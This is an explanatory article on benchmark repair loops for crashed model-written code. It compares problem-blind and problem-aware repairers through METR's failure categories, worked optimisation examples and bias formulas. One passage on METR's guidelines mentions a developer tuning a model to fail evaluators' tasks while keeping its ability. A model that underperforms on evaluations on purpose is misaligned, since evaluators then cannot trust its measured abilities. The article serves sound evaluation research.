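# Repairing crashed code inside language-model benchmarks, and why the repairer may be kept from seeing the problem

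## What is a repair loop, and why would an evaluator add one to a benchmark?

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems and a scoring rule that evaluators use to measure an ability of a language model. Some benchmarks ask the model to answer each problem by writing a program. The harness, which is the software that gives the model the problems and scores its answers, runs the program and compares its output with a reference answer. Often the program crashes and leaves no output to compare, so some evaluators add a repair loop. The harness passes the code and the error message to a repairer, runs the corrected version, and repeats until the program runs or the repairer reaches a limit on attempts. The repairer can be the tested model, another model, a fixed set of rules or a person. Some evaluators also withhold the problem from the repairer so that it cannot supply a solution the tested model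 failed to find.

### What a zero leaves open

A bottling plant has eleven lots of drinks to run through five machines. The time needed to clean the filling machine depends on which drink came before, and each lot must go from filling to capping without a wait. The task is to find the schedule that finishes soonest. *Agentic AI-Assisted Modeling for Production Scheduling* (Sánchez-Fernández, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira, 2026) tested three language models on this problem and five others. The models wrote Python scripts that described the problem to a solver, a program that searches for the best schedule that satisfies the stated rules.

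Suppose a script describes the plant correctly and the solver finds the best schedule, which takes 1,155 minutes. The next line calls a function to get each job's start time, but the solver's library has no such function. Python stops with an error message, and the benchmark records a wrong answer, just as it would for a script that described the plant incorrectly.

This happened a good deal. Of the 162 scripts in the study, 81 crashed, and 14 of those had already printed the right value when they did. All 81 scored zero. By comparison, only 17 scripts ran to the end and gave a wrong result or none. The authors counted 159 distinct coding errors, of which 43 were calls to names that do not exist in the library, mostly invented ways of reading out the solver's result. (Two of the three models were Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, which newer models had overtaken by the time the study appeared in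 October 2026, so nobody should carry the crash rate over to the best current models.)

To get a correct answer, the tested model has to formulate the problem as variables, constraints and an objective, and then write code that implements this formulation. There is good reason to think the formulation was sound in the 14 scripts that printed the right value before crashing. For the other 67 crashes, the score of zero doesn't show whether the formulation was sound.

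*DCP-Bench-Open* (Michailidis, Tsouros and Guns, 2025), a benchmark of 164 such problems, distinguishes three outcomes when a harness runs a program of this kind: a solution, a finding that no solution exists, or an error. A runtime error stops the program and produces a message. In *HeuriGym* (2025), another benchmark in which models write programs for optimisation problems, one script stopped because it imported a library that the test machine did not have, and another because it called a module as though it were a function. A competent programmer could act on either message without knowing the right answer to the problem.

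Wrong answers are harder to catch than crashes, and a repair loop that starts only after a crash does nothing about them. If a program leaves out a constraint, it may run without error and return a schedule that the plant could not follow. Sánchez-Fernández and colleagues also found nine coding errors where the script ran but did not match the formulation.

Crashes can also hide wrong formulations. *CP-SynC* (2026) tested several models on writing programs in MiniZinc, a specialised language for stating constraints, and found that syntax errors were the most common failure. Gemini made the most syntax errors but showed few errors of meaning, probably because it used up its allowed corrections on syntax and many of its programs never reached the later checks. Getting a crashed program to run may therefore show an evaluator that the formulation was wrong, or that it was right.

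Whether the original zero was a mistake depends on what the benchmark is for. Evaluators call a score valid if it measures what they say it measures. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to define the ability in advance, and to measure its components separately or at least keep them from confounding the result. A misremembered function name confounds the result if the claim is that the model can formulate scheduling problems, but the zero is correct if the claim is that the model can deliver a working scheduling script in one go.

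Sánchez-Fernández and colleagues ruled out automatic repair because they wanted to know what each set-up could produce on its own, at a fixed and comparable cost. So not every benchmark needs a repair loop, but one makes sense when the evaluator cares about something other than first-try code.

### Why elicit ability at all?

The usual argument for a repair loop comes from elicitation, an evaluator's effort to bring out the ability a model has. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government institute UK AISI, lists techniques such as better prompts, tools like a Python interpreter, choosing the best of several responses, and having the model refine its work in steps. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. That figure is for elicitation in general, not for repairing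 crashed code, but it suggests that a model's first response can be a poor guide to what people will eventually get out of it.

A low score can falsely reassure evaluators who are looking for dangerous abilities. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) met a version of this problem when they tested whether AI agents leak sensitive data, because an agent that fails to carry out its task leaks nothing and so may look safe. A model that drew up a sound plan for something harmful but got an import line wrong may also look safe, even though anyone who could fix the import would have the plan.

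METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous autonomous abilities, explained in its 2024 guidelines for capability elicitation why an evaluator should actively try to make a model succeed. Someone may fine-tune or otherwise modify the model after the evaluation, especially if its weights are public or stolen. Even if nobody does, it is hard to put an upper limit on what many users will achieve with clever prompts and tools. A developer might also have adjusted the model to fail the evaluator's particular tasks while keeping most of its underlying ability, and this is harder to get away with when the evaluator is trying to make the model succeed.

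METR's minimum for basic elicitation includes letting the model use a command line and see the output. A benchmark that runs each script once and never shows anyone the error falls below that minimum. This seems to be the most direct support for repair loops in METR's guidelines, though it only supports showing the tested model its own errors, not passing them to a separate repairer.

### METR's three kinds of failure

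Some failures remain after basic elicitation, and an evaluator cannot fix all of them without doing the model's work. METR proposes sorting these failures by how easily further elicitation would remove them.

Spurious failures are easy to fix and do not reflect a real limit of ability. The fix should also work on more or less any task, not just the one at hand. METR's examples include a bug that cuts off the task instructions, an ethical refusal, and an agent that submits its answer unchecked with plenty of budget left. When a spurious failure turns up in the final test, the evaluator corrects it by fixing the cause and running the task again, patching the failure and letting the model continue from there, or counting the run as a success.

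Real failures have no obvious fix. For example, the model may reason wrongly about a tricky technical concept or be unable to use information from earlier in its context. The evaluator should make a serious attempt to reduce these failures on a separate set of development tasks, but must not correct them in the final test.

METR calls the remaining group of failures tradeoffs. Each is easy to correct on a single task, but the same correction might hurt performance on others. For example, an agent that checks every step carefully may run out of budget, but telling it to hurry would make it do worse on other tasks. The evaluator can either fix these failures in the final test, as if they were spurious, or try to fix them on the development tasks and accept any that remain.

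The evaluator then has to distinguish spurious failures from other failures. METR's guidelines include a test for failures that come from a model's habits and assumptions, which METR calls disposition-based. An attentive person who can follow complex instructions, but has no particular domain expertise or special knowledge of the task, should be able to detect and correct the failure. METR adds that one could train GPT-4 to recognise examples with high accuracy, and that the failure should recur, mostly in the same direction.

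Under METR's categories, a call to a function that does not exist could be a spurious failure, a real failure or a tradeoff. METR counts a failure as spurious if the model hallucinates one specific type of thing, such as an unavailable tool, or if a single piece of text included in every prompt would fill the gap. It counts lack of domain knowledge as a real failure, and guessing at something instead of looking it up as a tradeoff.

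In the scheduling study, five recurrent mistakes made up more than half of all coding errors. In 29 cases, for instance, the script imported the same kind of function from the wrong part of the library, and a line or two in the prompt could have warned against that. These recurrent mistakes look spurious by METR's standard. But the study also had 27 errors of more than twenty different kinds, which no short warning could cover.

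The attentive person in METR's test would need some knowledge of Python to fix a Python script. That knowledge is arguably domain expertise when the benchmark is about programming, but arguably not when it is about planning. The test doesn't stop this person from reading the problem, since someone with no special knowledge of a task can still know what the task is. A repairer that sees only code and an error message therefore works under a tighter restriction than METR asked for.

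METR described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It said it had not run a full evaluation using the method or confirmed by experiment that the three kinds of failure form natural groups. It does not seem to have published a replacement. Its list of updates up to November 2026 shows none, but this is weak evidence because the list also omits the 2024 guidelines.

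Later guidance from other bodies is broader but less specific on this point. UK AISI's protocol covers "detecting and fixing egregious failures", and UK AISI has noted elsewhere that pass rates measure how often agents fail but not why, and that trouble with external tools may not indicate a limit of capability. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to read the transcripts of failed runs and sort the failures systematically, but leaves the categories to them. In January 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, described consistent practices for valid evaluation as "only beginning to emerge" in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. So METR's sorting, although it involves guesswork, remains the most usable rule for deciding which crashes an evaluator may fix.

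### Two opposite errors

An evaluator who never repairs anything may underestimate the tested model because of slips, but repairing freely may lead to an overestimate because the harness fixed some of the model's mistakes. METR acknowledges that its own method can produce a result that is too low if fixable limitations never show up as specific failures that an evaluator can correct, or too high if the evaluator wrongly treats failures as spurious.

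However, the guidelines guard more against scores that are too low than against scores that are too high. Under them, researchers should not use their discretion over excluded and repeated runs to lower the total score, and must meet strict conditions before rerunning a task because a *success* looked spurious. This makes sense for an organisation worried about missing a dangerous ability. A company choosing between two models to plan its deliveries has no reason to share the preference, since an inflated score could harm it as much as a deflated one.

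Software around a model can add a lot to its score. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, a system for office work called Leni beat the frontier model inside it by 11 percentage points on a spreadsheet benchmark and by roughly 15 on GAIA, a test for general assistants. Most of the gain came from the scaffolding, the routing of tasks and the use of specialist models, while verification alone added 1.5 points. Leni is much more than a repair loop, so the comparison is only an analogy, but reporting Leni's score as the model's own would overstate the model's ability by the whole difference.

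An invented example shows how the two errors interact in a repair loop. Suppose an evaluator wants to know how many of a benchmark's 100 problems the tested model formulates correctly, and the true figure is 70. Of those 70 programs, 30 run and 40 crash. Of the 30 programs with a wrong formulation, 20 crash and 10 run to a wrong answer. Without repair, the model scores 30, which is far too low. Now add a repairer that fixes 35 of the 40 correctly formulated programs that crashed, but also rethinks and solves the problem for 5 of the 20 wrongly formulated ones that crashed. The score becomes 30 + 35 + 5 = 70. This matches the true figure only by chance, because the five correctly formulated programs that stayed broken offset the five wrongly formulated ones that were counted as correct.

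With a weaker model, the same loop no longer happens to give an accurate score. Suppose the model formulates only 16 of the 100 problems correctly, and all 16 of those programs crash, along with 80 of the 84 unsound ones. At the same rates, the repairer fixes 14 of the sound programs and solves 20 of the problems the model formulated incorrectly. The model scores 34, more than double the true figure of 16, and 20 of those points are the repairer's work.

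A repair loop may fail to fix a crashed program whose logic was sound, or it may solve the problem for a program whose logic was not. The loop underestimates the tested model if the first error happens more often, and overestimates it if the second does. Withholding the problem from the repairer is meant to bring the second error close to zero, though the repairer may then fix fewer sound programs. The final score doesn't show which error was more common because it doesn't include a count of either.

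## What is the repairer shown, and how does the loop run?

A repair loop works with the problem (P), the tested model's formulation (M), its code (C), and the execution feedback (E), meaning whatever comes back when the harness runs the code.

1. The tested model reads P and writes M and a first version of C. Some benchmarks ask for C alone.
2. The harness runs C and records E.
3. If E contains no failure that calls for repair, or the repairer has used all its rounds, the loop ends and the harness scores the result.
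4. Otherwise the harness gives the repairer C, E and anything else the evaluator allows. The repairer returns a new C, and the harness goes back to step 2.

With a limit of three rounds, the harness runs at most four programs for each problem: the original and three corrections.

Evaluators differ most in what they allow at step 4. A problem-blind repairer gets the code and the runtime error, but not the problem, the tests or the answer. A problem-aware repairer also gets the problem.

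### Choices in setting up the loop

At step 3, the evaluator decides which failures call for repair. The narrowest choice is to repair only crashes. *SolverLLM* (2025), a system that turns written optimisation problems into solver code, sends the code back only after a runtime error. *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (2026) tested what models gain from access to a compiler, and repaired code only after compile errors. Such loops can run without a reference answer, whereas repairing wrong answers as well requires one, or at least a set of tests. For example, the loop in *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (2026) continues until the program passes every test or has been repaired five times.

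Some failures fall between a crash and a wrong answer. A solver may report that a problem is infeasible, meaning that no solution satisfies every constraint. The original problem may in fact have no solution, or the tested model may have written constraints that contradict each other. Designers disagree about whether to repair such programs.

An evaluator can also treat different failures differently. *OptiLoop* (2026) checks programs that plan supply chains, then accepts each program, makes a small code fix, or rewrites the formulation. In a version with no memory of earlier problems, 25.5% of the test scenarios ended with a code fix and 23.0% with a new formulation. So nearly half of those repairs replaced the part of the work that a benchmark of formulation is meant to measure.

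The evaluator must also choose which model repairs the code. In *Harnessing Language Models as Optimization Modeling Agents* (2026), the same model writes the program and revises it. A model that repairs its own code has normally read the problem already, so leaving the problem out of the repair prompt may change nothing. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) uses a minimal repair prompt, with the error message and a request for a corrected function. Such a prompt hides the problem from the model only if the harness also starts a new conversation and the code doesn't restate the task.

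*ORThought* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) allows three rounds of repair, while *SolverLLM* allows twelve. *FormalEvolve* (2026), which translates mathematical statements into the proof-checking language Lean, counts each repair toward the same limit as its other calls to the model. Designers also decide whether the repairer sees earlier rounds. In *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* (2026), each repair prompt includes all the earlier programs and the feedback on them, so the model can avoid repeating its mistakes.

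Some programs still crash after the last repair round. *SemOPT* (2026), which searches for good formulations, gives them a score of zero. On IndustryOR, a set of industrial problems, 36% of the programs that crashed during the search received this zero. An evaluator could instead exclude these programs, but that can raise the score. If 60 of 100 programs are right and 20 never run, the score is 60% when the 20 count as failures and 75% when the evaluator excludes them.

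Finally, the evaluator has to decide which version to score. In a loop that repairs only crashes, the evaluator can score the last version, because no earlier one ran to the end. A loop that responds to failed tests may run out of rounds on a version that passes fewer tests than an earlier one, so the evaluator should say in advance whether the last version or the best one counts.

### Rules that only tidy the code

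The most limited repairer is a fixed set of rules. Siddiq, da Silva Santos and colleagues (2024), in *SALLM*, used one in a benchmark of whether models write secure Python. Their harness applies three rules before it tests a program:

- If the model put explanations around its code, the harness keeps only the first block of code.
- If the model left out the function signature and imports that it was supposed to continue from, the harness puts them back at the top.
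- If the model kept writing after it had finished the function, the harness cuts the extra code. It recognises the end by patterns such as the start of another function or class.

The harness then discards any program that still doesn't compile. These rules deal mostly with the format of the model's response, and they cannot solve a problem. They also cannot fix the scheduling study's bottling-plant script, whose only fault was calling a function that didn't exist. Someone could write a rule for the 29 wrong imports in that study, but only after seeing the mistakes.

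A system can apply fixed rules before it asks a model to repair code. *LitterBox+* (2025), a tool that analyses programs in the teaching language Scratch, first applies rules that fix common syntax errors in a model's output. If its parser still cannot read some scripts, it sends only those back to the model, up to three times.

### Code and the error message

A model that sees only the code and the error can fix far more than a set of rules can. In the notation above, it computes a new program from C and E:

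C′ = R(C, E)

Esmail, Hammad and Nojiri (2026) describe a repairer of roughly this kind. Their system, CoLLM, writes code to analyse data from particle colliders. A physicist describes the analysis in plain language, and one language model turns the description into Python. If the program fails, a module called PyFixer passes it to a second model for repair.

PyFixer gives the second model the current program with numbered lines, information about the error and a general debugging prompt. Esmail and colleagues do not list the physicist's description among these inputs. They run the first model deterministically, so the same request should produce similar code each time, but add randomness to the second so that it tries different fixes. The user sets the maximum number of rounds, though most failures need only one or two.

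However, the debugging prompt gives the second model a lot of freedom. It tells the model to "Fix ALL issues, not just the reported one", to understand what the code is trying to do, and to keep all the original functionality. This makes sense for a physicist who wants a working analysis. In a benchmark, it would let the repairer change lines unrelated to the crash, based on its own guess about the program's purpose. An evaluator could keep PyFixer's inputs but ask for the smallest change that removes the reported error.

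Esmail and colleagues do not present the missing description as a safeguard. They had no reason to, since CoLLM is a working tool and nobody is using PyFixer to grade the first model. Published benchmarks that use a problem-blind model as the repairer and give protecting the score as the reason are hard to find, and none of the systems in this section does both. The nearest explicit rule applies to human repairers. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code* (2026), people repaired programs before grading and fixed only mistakes that were easy to deduce from the error message. Most of the evidence about problem-blind repair in benchmarks is therefore indirect.

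Two projects that use Lean come close to problem-blind repair, but neither is a clear example of it. *MathlibLemma* (2026) uses a model to repair mathematical statements while building a benchmark. The repairer gets the earlier versions of the code, the compiler's messages and an instruction to focus on making the statement compile. The code is itself the mathematical statement, so there is no separate problem to withhold. In *Fix, Not Just Resample* (2026), when a step of a proof fails, the repairer gets only the failed step, the error message and the proof state, which lists what remains to be proved at that point. The repairer therefore sees the relevant part of the problem, even if it isn't given the original theorem.

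Ordinary code can also reveal the problem. One task in LogiOR, a benchmark by Yang and colleagues, is to send 1,000 tons of goods by three routes at the lowest cost. In the reference program, the variable for total tonnage is set to 1,000, and comments beside the route costs give the distances and rates behind them. Anyone who read that program could reconstruct much of the task. Some of Siddiq and colleagues' programs contain the task description itself, because their second rule restores opening lines that include a plain-English account of what the function should do. The description does no harm when the repairer is a set of rules, but a model would read it.

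An evaluator who wants a problem-blind repairer should therefore check the code's comments, as well as the prompt, for descriptions of the problem. *FeedbackEval* (2025), a benchmark of code repair, lists the description of what a function should do separately from the faulty code, which makes it easier to give a repairer the code without the description. But removing every comment would also remove those that help the repairer keep the program's meaning intact.

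### Adding the formulation

An evaluator could also show the repairer the tested model's formulation, M, so that the repairer can check whether the code implements it. Suppose M includes the rule that each lot of drinks must go from filling to capping without a wait, but the code omits it. A repairer with M could restore the rule. If the rule is also missing from M, nothing in M would lead the repairer to add it.

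This seems a natural design for a benchmark of formulation, but published examples are again scarce. The closest is *SAC-Opt* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which extracts a list of constraints and an objective from the problem, then writes a piece of code for each. A model reads each piece and describes what it expresses. If the description doesn't match the original constraint, the system rewrites that piece from the constraint alone.

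The system rewrites code from the formulation alone when it finds a mismatch in meaning, before it runs the program. But when the assembled program crashes, Zhang and colleagues give the repairer the error message and the original problem description.

Passing M to the repairer also has practical obstacles. Many benchmarks ask only for code, so there is no separate M to pass on. Where M exists, it may repeat much of the problem in other words. The constraints that Zhang and colleagues extract, for example, are sentences in ordinary language. An accurate formulation therefore gives the repairer most of what it would need to solve the problem, though in that case the tested model has already formulated the problem correctly.

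### Adding the problem

ORThought, the system by Yang and colleagues, shows the repairer all four things:

C′ = R(P, M, C, E)

It uses one language model in two roles. The Model Agent reads the problem and writes the formulation and the code in a single response. The Solve Agent then runs the code and repairs it:

1. It runs the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and captures either the solver's output or the error messages.
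2. If the program ran, the loop ends. This applies whether the solver found an optimal solution or reported that the problem was infeasible or unbounded (meaning that the objective could improve without limit).
3. If the program crashed or the solver reported an error, the agent reads the problem, formulation, code and error together, and writes a brief diagnosis.
4. It writes a complete corrected program and returns to the first step, for at most three rounds.

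The Solve Agent never looks for mistakes in a program that runs. Yang and colleagues explain that this would require a reliable way to tell correct formulations from incorrect ones, which they consider an open problem. To keep repairs from changing the intended meaning, they instruct the agent that repaired code "must accurately implement the given mathematical model". They also cite evidence that switching between mathematical reasoning and debugging can make language models perform worse. These reasons concern how well ORThought solves problems, not how to measure a separate tested model fairly.

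The Solve Agent can see the problem, so only the instruction keeps it from reworking the formulation. An evaluator who adopted this design would need to check that the repairer followed that instruction.

The instruction also lets the agent fix more than the crash. Yang and colleagues say that repairs may correct mistakes in turning the mathematics into code, such as a reversed inequality. That mistake doesn't usually crash a program, so the agent usually won't be called on to fix it. But if the program also crashes because of a misspelled function name, the agent may fix both errors. A tested model could therefore score better by making an extra mistake.

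*FormalEvolve* also gives the repairer full information but tells it to limit its changes. The repairer sees the original mathematical statement in ordinary language, the Lean code and the compiler's error. Its prompt includes the instruction "Fix compilation only" and asks for minimal changes to things like types, names and imports. A separate prompt is used for code that compiles but has the wrong meaning. The compilation prompt is stricter than ORThought's because it rules out changes that aren't needed to fix the compiler error.

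Other designers ask the repairer to solve the problem. To create training data for another model, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Solver-Informed RL*, used a language model to produce practice problems with answers. When a program crashed, they gave the model the problem, the failed code and the error, and asked it to analyse the cause, list common pitfalls and write corrected code "to accurately solve the problem". The crash prompt doesn't include a separate formulation or ask the model to preserve the earlier approach.

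*StarOR* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same prompt for a different purpose. It builds a formulation in stages, trying several possibilities at each stage, and repairs the final program if it doesn't produce a result. The repair happens while it is answering benchmark problems, so any answers it gets through repair count towards its score.

The bottling plant example shows how much the prompt's wording matters. Suppose the tested model leaves the no-wait rule out of its formulation, and its program crashes on a bad function call. ORThought's Solve Agent is supposed to fix only the call, because the rule isn't in the formulation. A repairer with Chen and colleagues' prompt is supposed to also add the rule, because a schedule without it doesn't solve the problem. Although the two repairers see nearly the same information, only the second should return a program that gives the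 right answer.

They also treat infeasible results differently. ORThought accepts the result and stops. Chen and colleagues use a second prompt, which includes the formulation and asks for an improved one along with new code. Li and colleagues also use a second prompt, but theirs tells the model to "surgically patch the existing model and code" and not to start from scratch, so the repairer can correct the formulation there too.

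This is sensible if the aim is to get right answers, as it was for both groups. But if an evaluator used these prompts to measure how well a separate model formulates problems, the repairer would be allowed to redo the formulation being tested.

A repairer can also see the problem but get no feedback from running the code, which is the reverse of problem-blind repair. *Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right* (2026) includes comparison methods in which a model gets the problem, the formulation and the code, but no error message or solver result. The model has to find mistakes by reading, and the harness runs only the last complete version.

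### Adding test results or the answer

Execution feedback can contain more than an error message. On two of the three benchmarks in *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, the repairer sees a failed test's input, expected output and actual output. The third, LiveCodeBench, also has hidden tests. When a program fails one of these, the repairer learns only that a hidden test failed.

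*Dr. Boot* (2025), which trained models to repair their own code, likewise gave different feedback on different benchmarks. On MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, the repairer saw both the expected output and the program's actual output after a wrong answer. On APPS, it was told only that the code had failed the test, because the example tests overlapped with the hidden ones and showing the expected output could give away the answer. That reason doesn't automatically justify withholding the problem as well.

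*How Far Can LLMs Go in Generating Android Lint Checks* (2026) used an intermediate arrangement. It asked models to write programs that look for mistakes in Android apps. The model had a description of what to write, and after a failure it also received the compiler errors and the messages from failed tests. It never received the code of the tests or a reference solution.

*Prism* (2025) includes program repair among the abilities it measures. A component called the Problem Fixer gives the tested model its original solution, the tests and the error output, and the model tries to correct the solution. The benchmark measures repair ability by how often the model succeeds and how many repairs it needs, taken together.

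## Why does withholding the problem keep the repairer from solving it?

A repairer that cannot see the problem has no way to learn about a constraint the tested model left out, unless the code or the feedback hints at it. It can still correct a misspelt function name, because that requires only the program and some knowledge of the library.

### One small problem, three crashes

Suppose a plant makes x tonnes of a product that earns 3 per tonne and y tonnes of another that earns 2 per tonne. It can make four tonnes in total but has raw material for only two tonnes of the first product. The task is to maximise 3x + 2y with x + y ≤ 4, x ≤ 2 and neither amount negative. The best plan is two tonnes of each, which earns 10. Without the limit on x, the best plan would be four tonnes of the first product, which earns 12.

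A tested model might write this for the Gurobi solver, whose variables are non-negative by default:

```
x = m.addVar()
y = m.addVar()
m.addConstr(x + y <= 4)
m.addConstr(x <= 2)
m.setObjective(3*x + 2*y, GRB.MAXIMIZE)
m.optimise()
```

In **Case A**, the program crashes on its last line because it misspells the library function `optimize`. A repairer that hasn't seen the problem changes one letter, and the program returns 10. The tested model had formulated the problem correctly and now gets credit for it.

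In Case B, the program has the same misspelling but is also missing the line with x ≤ 2. A blind repairer changes the same letter, the program returns 12, and the harness correctly marks the answer wrong. A problem-aware repairer can read about the raw material and add the missing line, so the program returns 10. The tested model then gets credit for a constraint it didn't write.

**Case C.** The tested model included the limit on x but wrote it as `m.addConstraint(x <= 2)`, and the library has no function of that name. A good repairer corrects the name, but a careless one deletes the line, which also stops the crash. The program then returns 12, and the harness marks that answer wrong even though the tested model had the right formulation.

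| Case | Tested model's formulation | Blind repairer's result | Problem-aware repairer's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 10, rightly marked right | 10, rightly marked right |
| B | lacks x ≤ 2 | 12, rightly marked wrong | 10 if it adds the limit, wrongly marked right |
| C | right | 12 if it deletes the line, wrongly marked wrong | can check the problem and keep the limit |

Case B matters only if repairers that see the problem change more than the crash requires, and there is evidence that they do. Stoica, Rebedea and Mihaescu (2026), in *Large Language Models for Programming*, collected faulty programs that seven people had submitted to the contest site Codeforces, and each person's own later fix. They gave three OpenAI models the problem and the faulty program, and told them to change as few lines as possible and not to rewrite the solution. Where the person's fix had left at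 least 90% of the code unchanged, the models still changed more than the person did. By a measure of shared lines, GPT-5.1's fixes were on average 83% as close to the faulty program as the human fixes were, and GPT-5-nano's were 64% as close.

Stoica and colleagues sorted the programs into four groups, and in three of them GPT-5.1 also solved more problems from scratch than by repair. In the group with the largest human fixes, it solved 97% from scratch and 83% by repair. So when a repairer has the problem, solving it from scratch may be easier than working out what is wrong with someone else's program. Most of these programs had to pass hidden tests and weren't optimisation models, so this is evidence by analogy.

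Yang and colleagues tell their repairer to keep to the existing formulation, but this may not fully prevent it from solving the problem, because their diagnosis step lists mistakes in the formulation among the possible causes of a crash.

### The argument in terms of information

Mutual information, written I(A; B), measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Its unit is the bit, the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

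Since a blind repairer computes C′ = R(C, E), the new program can depend on the problem P only through the old program C and the feedback E. The data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, then gives

I(P; C′) ≤ I(P; C, E)

The repaired program cannot contain more information about the problem than the failed program and its feedback did. This holds even if the repairer makes random choices, as long as the problem affects those choices only through the failed program and its feedback.

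The feedback often adds no information about the problem beyond what is in the code. If a program contains all its own data, the error it produces on a given machine depends only on the code, so the right-hand side is just I(P; C). Feedback can add information about the problem if the program reads a data file or the harness reports test results.

For a numerical example of the inequality, suppose an evaluator writes four versions of the plant problem. Three limit x to 1, 2 and 3 tonnes, and the fourth has no separate limit. Their best plans earn 9, 10, 11 and 12 respectively. If all four are equally likely, identifying the one the tested model received takes two bits of information.

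In case A, the program contains the limit, so it carries both bits. In case B, the tested model leaves the limit out every time, so its four programs are identical and carry no information about the version. The repairer gets the same input for all four versions, and whatever it returns can be right for only one of them, so on average it is right at most a quarter of the time. The inequality does not apply to a repairer that sees the problem, because it can read the limit there.

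The inequality sets only an upper bound. In case C, the failed program contains the limit but the repaired one doesn't, so the repair has destroyed information. If the blind repairer sees only the latest version in later rounds, it can recover that information only by guessing.

The inequality also concerns information about the problem, which a repairer doesn't always need to produce a correct program. Suppose 90% of problems like this one had a limit of exactly 2. A blind repairer that always added x ≤ 2 would then be right 90% of the time without learning anything about the particular problem. So a repairer that can't consult the problem can still guess well.

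### When the code is the test item

In some benchmarks, the program defines the problem the tested model must solve. Suppose the test item is the plant program, and the model must read it and work out the best plan. If the program crashes on the line with x ≤ 2 and a repairer deletes that line, the item becomes easier. The model no longer has to divide production between two products and can put all four tonnes into the one that earns more. If the harness then gets its reference answer by running the repaired program, the harness will accept 12 as correct.

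Hiding a separate problem statement doesn't help here, because the code itself is the problem the model has to solve. An evaluator could instead repair each item once, before any model attempts it, compare the repaired version with the original, and then give every model the same version. If repairs have to happen later, the repairer should at least not see the tested model's answer, since it could otherwise change the item to fit that answer.

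A repair prompt in *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers* (2025) gives a repairer a similar freedom. The system has code for a logical constraint and code for an example that ought to satisfy it. When the example fails, the repairer may change the basic definitions, the constraint or the example. This is reasonable because any of them could be at fault, but it also lets the repairer make the check pass by choosing an easier example. The prompt is similar only in what the repairer may edit, since it describes the scenario and doesn't come from a benchmark that tests a separate model.

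### How far off is the score?

The two errors in cases B and C push the score in opposite directions. Their combined effect depends on four quantities:

- c is the share of all programs that crash.
- f is the share of crashed programs whose underlying solution was right.
- g is the share of crashed programs with a wrong solution that the repairer makes right.
- d is the share of crashed programs with a right solution that the repairer spoils. This includes programs it never gets to run, since they also score zero.

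Let s be the share of programs that run and give the right answer at first. The share of problems the tested model really solved is s + cf. After repair, the harness counts

s + c[f(1 − d) + (1 − f)g]

Subtracting the true figure from this leaves the bias:

c[(1 − f)g − fd]

The first term in the brackets is undeserved credit and the second is credit lost. They cancel when g/d = f/(1 − f). The earlier example with 100 problems came out at exactly 70 because two-thirds of its crashed programs were sound and g was twice d.

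If s = 50%, c = 0.2 and f = 0.6 (invented numbers), the true figure is 50% + 0.2 × 0.6 = 62%.

| Repairer | g | d | Score | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 | 50.0% | −12.0 |
| problem-aware | 0.5 | 0.02 | 65.8% | +3.8 |
| problem-blind | 0.05 | 0.05 | 61.8% | −0.2 |

The blind repairer spoils more than twice as many sound programs as the problem-aware one, but its score is much closer to the true score. In this example, it would have to spoil almost 35% of the sound programs before its score was too low by as much as the problem-aware repairer's is too high. Either repairer is much better than none.

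The bias also depends on f, which differs between tested models. With c still at 0.2, the problem-aware repairer adds 7.9 points to the score of a weak model with f = 0.2 and 0.6 points to that of a strong model with f = 0.9, so the gap between them shrinks by 7.3 points. With the blind repairer, the gap shrinks by only 1.4 points. The bias therefore matters even to an evaluator who only wants to rank models.

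The problem-aware repairer's g of 0.5 may be too high. *Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right* reports two similar rates for repairers that see the problem: Rescue, the share of wrong outputs the repairer corrects, and Regression, the share of right outputs it makes wrong. Given a simple prompt to find and fix errors in its own outputs, DeepSeek V4 Flash corrected 21.3% of the wrong ones and broke 0.3% of the right ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 7.9% and broke 6.6%. The paper's own system, which checks each change before accepting it, corrected 29.9% of GPT-5.6 Sol's wrong outputs and broke none of the right ones.

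With these rates as g and d in the example, the errors would be +1.7 points for DeepSeek, −0.2 for GPT-5.6 Sol with the simple prompt, and +2.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol's outputs with the more careful system. A repairer that sees the problem inflates the score more when it solves problems better and spoils less. The inflation is therefore not always large, and a repairer that spoils too much may cause none.

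However, these rates are only rough substitutes for g and d. They cover all outputs, including programs that ran, and the repairers received no error message. Rescue also counts corrected code, not just corrected formulations. In programs from methods without special training, 24.3% of the faults the system found were in implementation or reporting. To choose between a blind and a problem-aware repairer, an evaluator would need g and d measured for both on the same crashed programs, and such measurements are hard to find.

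### How code can restate the problem

The argument works best when the failed program contains the tested model's solution and little else about the problem. Real programs often contain more.

Comments are the clearest example. Suppose that in case B the tested model wrote "only 2 tonnes of raw material for x" above the objective but never turned this into a constraint. A blind repairer that reads the comment could add x ≤ 2. The inequality still holds because the limit was already in C. It is less clear whether the tested model deserves the credit. It noticed the limit, but it may have copied the sentence from the problem without working out how to use it. An unused line such as `x_max = 2` raises the same question.

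Names can also reveal what a program is for. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) gave language models the code of a Minesweeper game. GPT-4o recognised the game when the code had its original names. When the researchers replaced only the names, it described the code line by line and never mentioned Minesweeper.

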